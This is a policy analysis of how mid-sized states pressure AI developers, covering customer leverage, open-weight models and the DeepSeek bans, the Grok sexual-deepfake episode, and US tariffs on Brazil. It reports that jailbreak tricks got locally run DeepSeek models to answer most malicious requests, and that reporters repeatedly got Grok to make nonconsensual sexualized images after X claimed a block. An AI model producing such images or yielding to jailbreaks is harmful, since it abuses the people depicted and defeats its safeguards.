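In the earlier hypothetical country, businesses pay an AI company $8 million a month. Suppose $3 million of that comes from banks, hospitals and public bodies, and that they may buy only from suppliers that accept a new safety condition. If the company refused, it would lose $6 million in two months, more than the $5 million cost of the product change. But its losses would take more than five and a half years to reach the $200 million cost of the launch delay. As with a payment ban, the public would still have the service, so the government could keep the condition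 in place longer than a block. The government would have trouble if every developer refused, because its hospitals and ministries would then have to do without frontier models.

Even a very large customer may not get its way if the developer objects to the demand itself. In early 2026, the US Defense Department insisted that Anthropic allow any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic wouldn't give up its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the department labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Most middle powers would instead ask for more restrictions, but few could offer a contract as large as the department's.

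## What is left to enforce when a model's weights can be downloaded?

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. When a developer publishes the weights, the state loses most of its leverage over the developer but gains some over local companies that run the model. The developer can't switch off a downloaded copy and usually earns nothing from it, so blocking the developer's website or freezing its bank account doesn't affect people who already have the files.

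### How far behind are they?

Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models. On December 3, 2026, the leader was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI in Beijing. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares these models with closed ones, which are available only through their developer's service or partners. It measures how long ago a closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index of many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days before December 3. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, but the gap grows between releases because a downloaded copy doesn't improve.

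Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the average gap between open-weight and closed models at about four months in September. The gap is larger for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model on such tasks. In July, British and American government testers compared an earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, with closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target in 41 tests, while the best closed models succeeded in about 20. But the testers had turned off the closed models' external safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. Someone who runs Kimi K3 can leave such safeguards out, so the gap is probably smaller for a criminal.

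Businesses already use open-weight models heavily. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, an American company that runs these models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day in August. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, though OpenAI's volume has probably grown since.

### What hardware do they need?

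The chips that run a model need enough memory to hold it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips before counting the memory needed for users' conversations. A company would need three standard eight-chip servers, which probably cost well over half a million dollars.

Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and might just fit on one such server. Enthusiasts can also connect several expensive desktop computers to run a model that size slowly for one person. A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 15 gigabytes and runs on a good gaming computer, and one with 4 billion fits on a phone.

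A single release can include several of these sizes. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model, which has 671 billion parameters, and six smaller models trained on R1's answers. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters.

### Italy orders DeepSeek to stop

DeepSeek also offered R1 through its own chatbot, which stored users' data in China. On January 28, 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, which had acted against ChatGPT in 2023, asked the company what personal data it collected, why, and on what legal basis. DeepSeek replied the next day that it hadn't entered the Italian market, didn't plan to, and wasn't subject to EU data protection law. It also said it had removed its app from Italian app stores.

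But the website still worked, and people who had already registered could log in. On January 30 the Garante ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists the violations. DeepSeek hadn't properly answered the authority's questions, its privacy policy was only in English and didn't give a legal basis for each use of data, it stored data in China without the required security safeguards, and it had no representative in the EU.

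DeepSeek fixed some of this later. It added a European section to its privacy policy in February, and in May it appointed a Vienna firm as its EU representative, one week after Greece's data protection authority ordered it to. But it kept storing Europeans' data in China. The Italian ban was still in force a year later, according to Christakis's *DeepSeek and the China data question*, and the Garante doesn't appear to have lifted it since.

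DeepSeek was more cooperative with Italy's competition authority, which opened a separate investigation in June 2025 into whether the company adequately warned users that its chatbot could make things up. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments* (2026) reports that the authority closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments. A clearer warning costs very little compared with moving Europeans' data out of China.

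### South Korea gets changes in ten weeks

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) also questioned DeepSeek in January 2025. The company admitted that it hadn't paid enough attention to Korean privacy law. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek agreed to the PIPC's recommendation to suspend the app while it made improvements. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Korean stores on February 15.

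In April the PIPC reported that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The data included the text of users' questions, which went to Volcano, a ByteDance subsidiary. DeepSeek also had no age check, although it said it didn't collect data from children under 14 (Radio Free Asia, *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas*, 2025).

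By then DeepSeek had added an age check, let users opt out of having their questions used for training, and stopped sending those questions to Volcano. On April 28 it published a privacy policy in Korean, and the app returned to the stores the same day. The PIPC's recommendations became binding once DeepSeek accepted them, and the commission planned to inspect the company at least twice a year. When downloads resumed, the commission hadn't confirmed that DeepSeek had deleted the questions already sent to Volcano, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The PIPC doesn't appear to have suspended the app again.

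*DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) offers three reasons why DeepSeek cooperated more in Seoul than in Rome. South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC, had a reputation for tough enforcement and had ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. South Korea also had strict rules on local representatives, and DeepSeek may have valued the Korean market more. The rules on representatives probably mattered least, because DeepSeek named a representative in February, before South Korea tightened the rules in April.

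### The same model from other companies

Neither case stopped people in Italy or South Korea from using R1. The Garante's order covered only the "DeepSeek service", meaning the company's own app, website and related software. A company in Milan could still download R1 and run it on its own servers without sending DeepSeek any data. Microsoft and Amazon began offering R1 to their cloud customers the same week as the Italian order.

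Christakis and Raj point out that downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, rose 960 percent in the nine months after R1's release. They conclude that regulators did little to slow DeepSeek's growth worldwide. But the Italian and Korean regulators were trying to protect users' data, not restrict downloads. Anyone who ran R1 locally avoided the data problem the regulators had objected to.

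Hosting a model locally doesn't fix its behavior. Christakis describes tests in which American government testers ran DeepSeek's models on their own machines. When the testers used well-known tricks for getting around refusals, the models complied with 94 to 100 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 5 to 12 percent for American models.

The company hosting an open-weight model can change how the model behaves by adding filters or retraining it. In February 2025, for example, Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on topics censored in China. A state could order a local host to make such changes to an open-weight model, which it can't do with a closed model.

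### Who can the state give orders to?

| Layer | How many there are | What an order can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Download sites | A few large ones and many mirrors | Make new downloads harder |
| Local hosts | Perhaps dozens in a middle power | Add filters, keep records, retrain the model or shut it off |
| App stores | Two main ones | Remove a named app |
| Business users | Many thousands | Stop use by supervised firms and public bodies |
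| Individuals | Potentially millions | Very little |

A government could order a download site such as Hugging Face, an American company with an office in Paris, to withdraw a model, or tell telecom operators to block the site. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, but developers there get the same files from mirror sites. Even a developer can't reliably recall its weights. In 2023 someone leaked Meta's first Llama model, which Meta had given only to approved researchers, and copies kept circulating after Meta sent takedown requests.

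Hosting sites can recognize an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Christakis notes that a search for "deepseek-r1" on Hugging Face returned more than 1,000 altered versions. Security researchers found no vulnerabilities in the official weights, but some altered versions could run hidden code on the user's computer. Removing only the official copy could push people toward these versions.

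**Local hosts** are the cloud companies, telecom operators and universities that run models for other people. The state where they operate already controls their permits and electricity, and it can also give orders to the people who run the model. India's IT minister said in early 2025 that DeepSeek's model could run on Indian servers after security checks. A government could go further and let hosts offer only models that had passed its tests. It would also have to deal with foreign hosts such as Fireworks, which can serve local customers over the internet.

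Apple and Google can remove DeepSeek's app from their app stores, but another company's app can use the same model under a different name. In June 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported DeepSeek's app to both companies as illegal content because it sent users' data to China. The notice wasn't binding, and both companies declined to remove the app. In India, they removed Bitchat after a binding order.

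**Business users.** In October 2026, the United States ordered its civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek, including other companies' products built on its models. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that such products are hard to track. To find them all, an agency would have to make suppliers disclose which models they use. A bank's regulator could require the same disclosure, but small businesses have no supervisor who would check.

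**Individuals.** A person who runs a model at home doesn't need a hosting company, and the government usually can't see what they do with it. But the government can still make it a crime to possess the model. In 2025 the British government proposed up to five years in prison for possessing AI tools designed to make sexual images of children. Police could find such a tool while searching a suspect's computer for other reasons. A possession ban suits a tool with one clearly criminal purpose, but few governments would want to search homes for a general-purpose chatbot.

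### Do open weights weaken the state or help it?

Open weights make national enforcement harder in some ways and easier in others, and the size of the model largely determines which effect is stronger. Enforcement is harder because the state has no provider to threaten and can't recall the copies. It is easier when the model moves from a data center in Texas to one in Jakarta, where a local company has to obey local law.

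The first view is mostly right about small models. Once someone has one on a laptop, they can use it without going through any company. Small models are weaker than frontier models, but they catch up quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that a single gaming graphics card could run models as good as the frontier models of about a year earlier. A state that keeps a dangerous ability off local servers may therefore gain only about a year before people can get the same ability at home.

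A model that needs one server is harder to classify. A state can find a company that sells access to the model, because the company has to advertise, but the state would struggle to find a law firm or a criminal group that bought a server for its own use.

The second view works best for the largest models, such as Kimi K3. Few people can afford to run one themselves, so most users need a host. Suppose a local host earns $1 million a month, owns $10 million of servers, and sees a 50 percent chance that the government will close it for three months and seize the servers. Its expected loss is $6.5 million, half that of the foreign company in the earlier example, although the host earns only a tenth as much. Complying with an order to add a filter would probably cost it far less.

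But there is a limit to what the government can demand of local hosts, because customers can send their questions to a host abroad if a required filter makes the local service slow or expensive. As with data localization, the government could prevent this more easily at banks and ministries than among consumers. Regulating local hosts also gives it almost no leverage over Moonshot, which loses little or nothing when a host in Jakarta shuts down and has no reason to delay its next model.

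Local hosting protects a country from a sudden loss of access. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one way for states to prepare for this, but warn that these models are "more politically exposed" than people commonly assume. A copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro in Jakarta would keep working if Moonshot stopped publishing weights, but it wouldn't improve. If no other company published a stronger open-weight model, Indonesia would be at least 15 months behind the frontier by December 2027. It would still need imported chips to run its copy.

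## Have these measures changed how frontier models behave?

Governments have changed what some AI products do, mostly by getting developers to add filters and settings around a model. There is much less evidence that a middle power has changed a frontier model itself. Grok is the best test so far, because in January 2026 many governments objected to the same behavior within a few weeks, and journalists then checked whether it had stopped.

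### X's changes to Grok

Dias, citing the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports that Grok made more than 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days from December 29, 2025, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. On January 2 France called the images "clearly illegal", according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). Chan (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* that governments around the world were complaining by January 6.

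| January 2026 | What governments did | What X changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2–9 | France and India objected, Malaysia sent X two notices, and Indonesia criticized Grok's lack of safeguards | On January 9, limited some image requests to paying users |
| 10–14 | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok; Britain and California opened investigations | Late on January 14, limited edits of real people's photos, partly by country |
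| 16–20 | The Philippines blocked Grok; three Brazilian agencies sent X their recommendation | On January 20, by its own account, blocked nonconsensual images worldwide |
| 26 | The European Union opened a formal investigation | Announced nothing new |

The first limit was easy to avoid. TechSpot reports that it blocked free users only when they asked Grok for an image in a public reply. They could still edit photos on X's desktop site or by long-pressing an image in the X app, and the standalone Grok app hadn't changed.

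In a January 14 statement quoted by DW, X said that nobody, including paying subscribers, could any longer use the Grok account to edit photos of real people into revealing clothing. X said it would also geoblock the making of such images "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", which TechSpot says include Britain. PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026) reports that when the Associated Press tried the tools the next morning, free users could still edit images with a button on X and on Grok's website and app, and a free account in California could still make pictures of people in bikinis.

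X Brasil reported the worldwide block in a January 27 letter to the Brazilian authorities. The company said the block began on January 20 and covered all users, both in Grok and through the @Grok account. It said filtering was difficult because some users wrote prompts that looked harmless and the software had trouble telling different levels of clothing apart. X dealt with images of minors first and adults later, and it removed 5,300 posts and suspended 730 accounts. These are all filtering and moderation measures, which a company can add without retraining a model.

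### Which government can take credit?

The timing doesn't let us credit the changes to any single government. X introduced the January 9 limit before any country had blocked Grok, so the blocks can't have caused it, though the earlier complaints and notices may have. The January 14 limits came four days after Indonesia's block, three days after Malaysia's, and two days after Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened its investigation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation also on January 14 and urged xAI to act immediately, according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026). His announcement probably came too late to prompt the limits X announced that evening, unless X expected it.

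X tied its geoblock to illegality, which is slight further evidence that it was worried about fines and lawsuits. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. In serious cases it can ask a court to make payment firms, advertisers or internet providers cut the service off, as Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains. If X had mainly wanted to end the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks, it could have turned off image editing only in those countries. But both countries also considered the images illegal, so X may have geoblocked them there too.

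The evidence that Brazil prompted X's worldwide block is weak. The three Brazilian agencies sent their recommendation on the day X says it introduced the block, and X must have started the work earlier. But Brazil's justice ministry had already been questioning X, and X Brasil sent it a letter about Grok's safeguards on January 19. The EU opened its formal investigation six days after the claimed block, although PBS reports that it was already looking into Grok in mid-January. India's 72-hour ultimatum led X to block posts and delete accounts, which dealt with images Grok had already made.

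The governments together probably made X act sooner and do more than it would have on its own. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first to block Grok, but nobody outside X can tell how much their blocks added to the pressure from the threat of British fines.

Ofcom's influence is much clearer in a smaller change. While investigating X, it found that people using accounts without an age check could see age-restricted pornography in certain circumstances. It told X, which fixed the fault immediately, so there is little doubt about the cause. But the fault was in X's age checks and was unrelated to the reports about Grok.

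### Did Grok stop making the images?

Reuters tested Grok from January 14 to 16 and again on January 27 and 28, as reported in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok photos of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked it to put the person in a sexually provocative or humiliating pose, and invented stories in which the person hadn't consented. They didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts.

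Grok made sexualized images in 45 of 55 attempts in the first round. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. In the second round, a week after the claimed worldwide block, Grok complied in 29 of 43 attempts. These results contradict X's statement that nobody could make nonconsensual images of real people with Grok.

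The success rate fell from 82 to 67 percent between the rounds. If nothing had changed and the attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. The reporters may also have used different prompts, so the numbers don't show whether Grok improved. There is also no similar test from before January 14 to compare them with. The reporters did find that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing the earlier flood of images. That may have reduced the harm considerably, since a public post can reach far more people than an image in a private chat.

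All the reporters were in the United States and Britain, so the test doesn't show what residents of Indonesia or Malaysia could make. But it does show that X could have done more to prevent these images, using methods that already existed. Reuters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time.

In March, Grok could still turn photos of clothed women into topless images. IO+'s *Dutch court bans Grok AI from making non consensual nudes* reports that Offlimits, a Dutch organization that fights online sexual abuse, demonstrated this in court. Offlimits had sued xAI and X because it thought regulators were moving too slowly, Jahangir (2026) reports in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*. xAI said it had taken measures against such images, but the judges rejected that defense because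 Offlimits had used Grok to make a video of a nude person shortly before the hearing, according to Al Jazeera's *Dutch court bans xAI’s Grok from generating nonconsensual nude images*.

In June an investigation found explicit AI images of famous women still available on Grok, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). This is weaker evidence about how the model behaves, because old images can stay online after a company fixes the tool that made them.

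Ofcom planned its own tests for February and March, using accounts and devices under its control, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. Its October update gives no results, and the investigation was still open then. The EU hadn't decided its case by December 3 either, more than ten months after opening it, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

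### What do the laws require of developers?

Perhaps governments got so little from X because few of their laws address models at all. In the most detailed study of this, by Schwab and colleagues, five researchers searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of twenty middle-power jurisdictions, including the EU, up to July 30, 2026. They found 101 documents that dealt with general-purpose AI and extracted 382 provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They used an AI model to help with much of the extraction, a researcher checked every entry, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

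Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, were in binding law. The EU had 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten jurisdictions had none. These counts measure how much governments have written rather than how strict the rules are, because the researchers normally counted each section of a document as one provision. They also left out military rules and court decisions, so the Dutch order against Grok wouldn't count. They studied the text of the rules and did not examine whether companies follow them.

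Most of the prohibitions, 90 of 127, banned uses of AI, while 24 banned capabilities and 13 banned harmful outcomes. For example, a use ban might prohibit publishing a sexual deepfake, and a capability ban might prohibit offering a model that can make one. Regulators can test for a capability before release, but they can usually enforce a use ban only after someone has broken it. About half of the use bans were binding, compared with a fifth of the capability bans. None of the 127 specified how capable a model must be before the ban applies, and 56 percent didn't say how anyone would detect a violation.

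Model testing has the least legal force behind it. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating AI or checking claims about it, but only six were binding. Two of those six apply to the company that built the model. One, in the EU's AI Act, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for dangerous behavior, but lets them do the testing themselves.

The other is Article 30 of South Korea's AI act. Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but later count Article 30 as such a duty. The article's wording may explain the inconsistency. It requires companies to make an effort to get certification before they offer "high-impact" AI, such as a system that screens job applicants. A company could probably satisfy that duty without anyone testing the underlying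 model.

Existing rules can also fail because nobody enforces them. The EU's Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle found that X's three annual reports never assessed Grok, although it was built into the platform. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a low risk. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether adding rules is better than enforcing the old ones.

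### South Korea's AI act

South Korea is the only country in the sample that has written its own binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. Its AI act took effect in January 2026. Companies whose models meet certain conditions must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the government. The act also applies to foreign companies that serve South Koreans.

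Most models are exempt from these duties. Under the decree that implements South Korea's act, a company has them only if it trained the model with at least 10^26 computing operations, the model uses the most advanced technology, and its risks are severe enough. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, unless the developer can show otherwise. A developer could train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and face extra duties in Europe but not in South Korea.

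The penalties are small too. The act as passed caps fines at 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government said it wouldn't impose any for at least the first year. Under the earlier formula for when a company complies, a fine that size would hardly justify a day of engineering work at a frontier developer. The government can also order a company to correct a violation, but the fine for ignoring the order has the same cap.

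Schwab and colleagues found that the act had no system for reporting serious AI incidents. In the summer of 2026, the government was consulting on a draft that might partly fill this gap. By contrast, South Korea's privacy regulator, which had older and stronger powers, brought about the changes to DeepSeek.

### Brazil's AI bill

Brazil's bill PL 2338/2023 would go further than any binding law now in force there. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. According to Schwab and colleagues, it was still in committee on July 30, 2026, more than three years after its introduction.

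The bill would require developers to assess their systems and report serious incidents, though it leaves the reporting deadline to sector regulators. It would also ban systems that facilitate the creation of child sexual abuse material. Two law scholars Dias interviewed want it to go further, arguing that Brazil should treat an image generator without basic safeguards as an "excessive risk" and require developers of such tools to test them under a regulator's supervision before release. One of them, Mariana Valente, pointed out that current Brazilian law doesn't explicitly require testing before launch.

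If that duty had been law in Brazil in 2025, Brazil could have asked for xAI's test results before Grok's image tools became available there. It would still have needed a way to punish xAI for launching without them, and the bill wouldn't increase the company's assets in Brazil.

### When does a rule change a product everywhere?

A company that receives a national order can change its product worldwide, make a separate version for that country, or withdraw. It will usually choose whichever costs least. Suppose an image filter required by one country would cost a company $1 million a year in lost business elsewhere, while building and testing a separate version without the filter would cost $3 million. The company would use the filter everywhere. But if the earlier hypothetical country, where the company earns $10 million a month, demanded a three-month delay to a new model, the company could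 withhold the model only there and lose at most $30 million, whereas delaying the launch worldwide would cost it $200 million.

Writers disagree about which of these cases is typical. Christoph thinks companies can easily divide AI compliance by market, in contrast to compliance with European privacy law. That law made companies rebuild the systems that stored and processed personal data, and once they had paid for this, they had no reason to keep a weaker system running elsewhere. With AI, they can keep the same model and vary only the documents. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because some safety rules may eventually require changes to the model itself.

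Iradukunda thinks that exception already covers the safety measures in the EU's code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and xAI signed only its safety chapter. But these companies were already testing their models for dangerous abilities, so we can't tell from their signatures how much the code changed their behavior.

A company can sometimes combine worldwide and local limits, as X did with Grok. X applied one limit to everyone and another only where the images were illegal. It could do this because a filter checks requests without changing the model, and because X can estimate a user's location from their internet address.

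The Dutch court made it harder for xAI to comply by restricting Grok in only one country, because its order of March 26 protects the people in the photos. It banned Grok from undressing people who live in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. If a user in Texas uploads a photo of someone in Utrecht, X can tell roughly where the user is, but Grok doesn't check where the person in the photo lives. Offlimits (2026) therefore argues that xAI may not offer the function anywhere in the world. That is the winning side's interpretation, but it would be hard for xAI to comply in any other way.

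The court also barred xAI from offering Grok on X while it was violating the order, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). The penalty is €100,000 a day, capped at €10 million, the European Audiovisual Observatory notes, so it stops growing after 100 days. A company determined to keep the function could afford the maximum penalty.

A company may also change a product everywhere because it can't tell its users apart quickly enough, as happened with Anthropic's two restricted models in June 2026. Age checks and payment records could make users easier to tell apart, which would help developers comply with one country's rules without changing the product in others.

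### Has a middle power delayed or altered a frontier release?

Regulators have delayed AI products in their own markets several times. In June 2023 Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard because Ireland's data protection authority hadn't received enough information about it. Google launched Bard in Europe a month later with more explanation and more user controls. Bard had been available in about 180 other countries since May, so the delay affected only Europeans.

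Some regulators have affected which data companies use to train their models. In August 2024, the same Irish authority took X to court over its use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to stop using posts collected from May 7 to August 1. In July 2024, Brazil's data protection agency, ANPD, ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data. Meta suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil in response. ANPD lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users, give them an easy way to object, and leave out data from people under 18.

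These orders concerned training, so they could affect a model that people use worldwide. But a model trained on trillions of words probably behaves much the same without one region's posts. The regulators wanted to protect personal data and weren't trying to make the models safer.

Britain has probably influenced frontier models more directly, and without enforcing anything. Its AI Security Institute tests models that developers voluntarily submit. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent's and GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse, and that it had made fixes as a result. OpenAI uses those safeguards in many countries. OpenAI wanted the help of Britain's skilled testers, but the institute has no legal power to demand a fix or stop a release, so this works only while the company agrees.

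In all these cases, the developer could either keep to its worldwide schedule or decide for itself what to fix. The cases don't show that a middle power can force a developer to hold back a frontier model everywhere.

### Should middle powers try to steer frontier development?

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht argues against trying to influence American and Chinese developers through European law, treaties or other middle powers' leverage. He is writing mainly for people who want safer AI and hope to achieve it this way. He thinks the approach was always difficult and no longer works.

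Leicht's main evidence is the EU's AI Act, which is unpopular and has been slow to take effect. He considers its code of practice for frontier models well designed, but expects a developer to ask the US government for help as soon as a requirement becomes costly. He also doubts that the code achieves much more transparency than the 2025 California law on frontier models. He thinks European privacy law succeeded partly because officials settled it before most politicians were paying attention, whereas AI now gets so much attention that foreign governments and companies resist AI rules from the start.

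Leicht adds that trying can do damage, because American opponents can dismiss safety rules as European interference. He says governments also lose trust in advisers who want them to use their limited leverage over Washington for the whole world's benefit. He would rather those advisers help middle powers prepare for AI they can't control, by strengthening defenses against misuse and protecting workers' incomes. He concedes that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but calls using it "economically suicidal".

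Schwab and colleagues reply that middle powers have largely made this change already, because most of their rules cover how people use AI. If so, Leicht's criticism applies more to advocates than to the laws these countries have passed, and the countries can't improve their position much by abandoning development rules, because they have few.

A second reply is that rules on deployment can require changes by the developer. Indonesia's ban on prohibited content regulates a service in Indonesia, but only X could add a filter to Grok. Leicht partly agrees, writing that a condition for entering a vital market effectively regulates development if a company can't make a separate product for that market. But he objects that the United States will also treat such a condition as regulation of development.

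Smaller countries could also rely on the EU's powers. The EU's AI Office can demand information from developers, evaluate models, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. Iradukunda suggests that other countries collect their own records of serious incidents and share them with the office. Kenya, for example, could then contribute evidence to a case it couldn't pursue alone. The EU would still decide which cases to pursue, and Iradukunda warns that the office has too few staff. The slow Grok investigation gives Leicht's side good reason to doubt that the office would act quickly.

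The better approach depends partly on the harm. A government can protect hospitals from AI-assisted hacking by fixing their software, whatever a developer does with its next model. Sexual deepfakes have no similar defense, because anyone with a photo and an image generator that allows them can make one. The government can punish the person who made it, if the police can find them, but only the company that runs the generator can refuse the request.

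## What can the developer's home government do in return?

A developer that objects to a foreign order can ask its own government for help. The United States has imposed tariffs on Brazil partly over Brazilian orders to American social media companies. Brazil has kept its digital rules so far, but the tariffs affect far more money than any chatbot earns there, so a dispute over one service can become very expensive for the state that starts it. A home government can also cut off access to models. In June 2026, the United States made an American developer withdraw two models worldwide in one evening.

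### The trade case against Brazil

On July 30, 2025, President Donald Trump used emergency powers to order a 50 percent tariff on many Brazilian goods. In the order, he objected to the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro and to Brazilian orders against American social media companies. The same day, the US Treasury sanctioned Alexandre de Moraes, the judge who had suspended X in 2024. The sanctions froze any assets he had in the United States and barred Americans from doing business with him. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in December.

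The emergency tariffs lasted about half a year, until the US Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that emergency powers didn't allow them (Xinhua, *U.S. unveils 25 pct tariffs on certain goods from Brazil*, 2026). By then the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) was preparing replacements under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets it investigate foreign practices that burden American commerce and respond with tariffs after taking public comments. It had opened such an investigation in July 2025, citing Brazil's "attacks on American social media companies" (USTR, 2025).

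In findings published on June 1, 2026, USTR (2026) objected to secret Brazilian court orders that made platforms remove political posts and suspend the profiles of US residents, sometimes worldwide. It also objected to Brazil's enforcement of those orders through fines, limits on companies' access to their accounts and to payment processing, and in at least one case the shutdown of a whole site. Brazil used most of these methods against X in 2024. The findings concern social media and don't mention AI, but Brazil would have to use the same methods against an AI developer that ignored its orders.

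The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, announced a 25 percent tariff on certain Brazilian goods on July 15, 2026. He accused Brazil of "punishing U.S. technology companies for refusing to censor political speech" (USTR, 2026). The tariff took effect a week later, with exemptions for coffee, beef and some orange products. Some goods also face a 12.5 percent duty that the United States imposed on 60 economies. A US trade court heard a challenge to that duty in September (Petrov, 2026), but the case doesn't affect the 25 percent tariff.

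*Brazil Awaits US Tariff Offer After Lula Win* (Silva, 2026) reports that by late October, duties of 25 or 37.5 percent applied to $10.8 billion of Brazilian exports. If that is one year's trade and that trade didn't shrink, importers would owe at least $2.7 billion a year. If the government of the earlier hypothetical country risked tariffs on this scale over one company's chatbot, the duties at stake would be more than 20 times the $120 million a year the company earns there.

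### Brazil's answer

Brazil rejected the tariff at once. ANI's *Brazil Retaliates Against US 25% Tariffs on Goods* (2026) reports that the government promised to go to the World Trade Organization and to use its reciprocity law, which lets it answer foreign trade measures with its own. Brazil's measures can include suspending intellectual property rights, which would matter to a software company. In August President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva started the process under that law, but Brazil asked for consultations first and didn't retaliate. *Brazil's Lula triggers reciprocity process against US tariffs* (Savarese, 2026) reports Lula saying the move showed "that we are not to be taken lightly". He won reelection on October 25.

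A month later, on November 25, the United States proposed a further 10 percent tariff on finished aircraft and higher duties on some sugar, both of which the earlier tariffs had spared. Greer said this should "help bring Brazil to the table", according to Xinhua's *U.S. proposes new tariffs on Brazilian imports* (2026). Brazil replied that it would not yield and that the real aim was to make it change its rules on digital commerce and the payment system Pix. Xinhua's *Brazil expresses indignation over proposed new U.S. tariffs* (2026) adds that Brazil had been waiting since August for Washington to send the terms of a possible trade agreement.

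The 25 percent tariff is in force, but the aircraft and sugar measures are still proposals. The Rio Times' *US Weighs Higher Tariffs on Brazilian Sugar* (2026) reports that the proposed sugar duty is $0.44 to $0.60 per kilogram and that comments are due by December 30. A hearing follows on January 14, 2027.

The pressure hasn't visibly stopped Brazil from regulating technology companies. CADE, the competition authority, upheld its daily fine on Meta in April 2026, during the investigation. The lower house passed the digital markets bill on December 3, eight days after the United States proposed the new tariffs. But the pressure may have deterred officials from giving other orders, which outsiders couldn't see. Brazil's three agencies have apparently never fined X over Grok. Fear of retaliation could be one reason, although slow procedures would explain it just as well.

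The American case may also have less effect on digital rules because it is so broad. USTR's complaints extend to ethanol, deforestation, patents, corruption and Brazil's tariff preferences for Mexico and India. Brazil could give up every digital rule that Washington dislikes and still face the tariff over the other complaints.

### What Indonesia and Malaysia promised

The United States has also used the threat of tariffs to get promises about digital rules in advance. In a trade agreement signed with the United States on October 26, 2025, Malaysia agreed not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies, and not to make American social media and cloud companies pay part of their Malaysian revenue into a domestic fund. It also agreed not to require American companies to hand over technology, source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing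 business.

Indonesia agreed on a framework with the United States in July 2025 and signed the full agreement on February 19, 2026. Under the framework, Indonesia would recognize the United States as a country that protects personal data adequately, so that companies could send Indonesians' data there. It would also drop its tariff categories for "intangible products", such as downloaded software.

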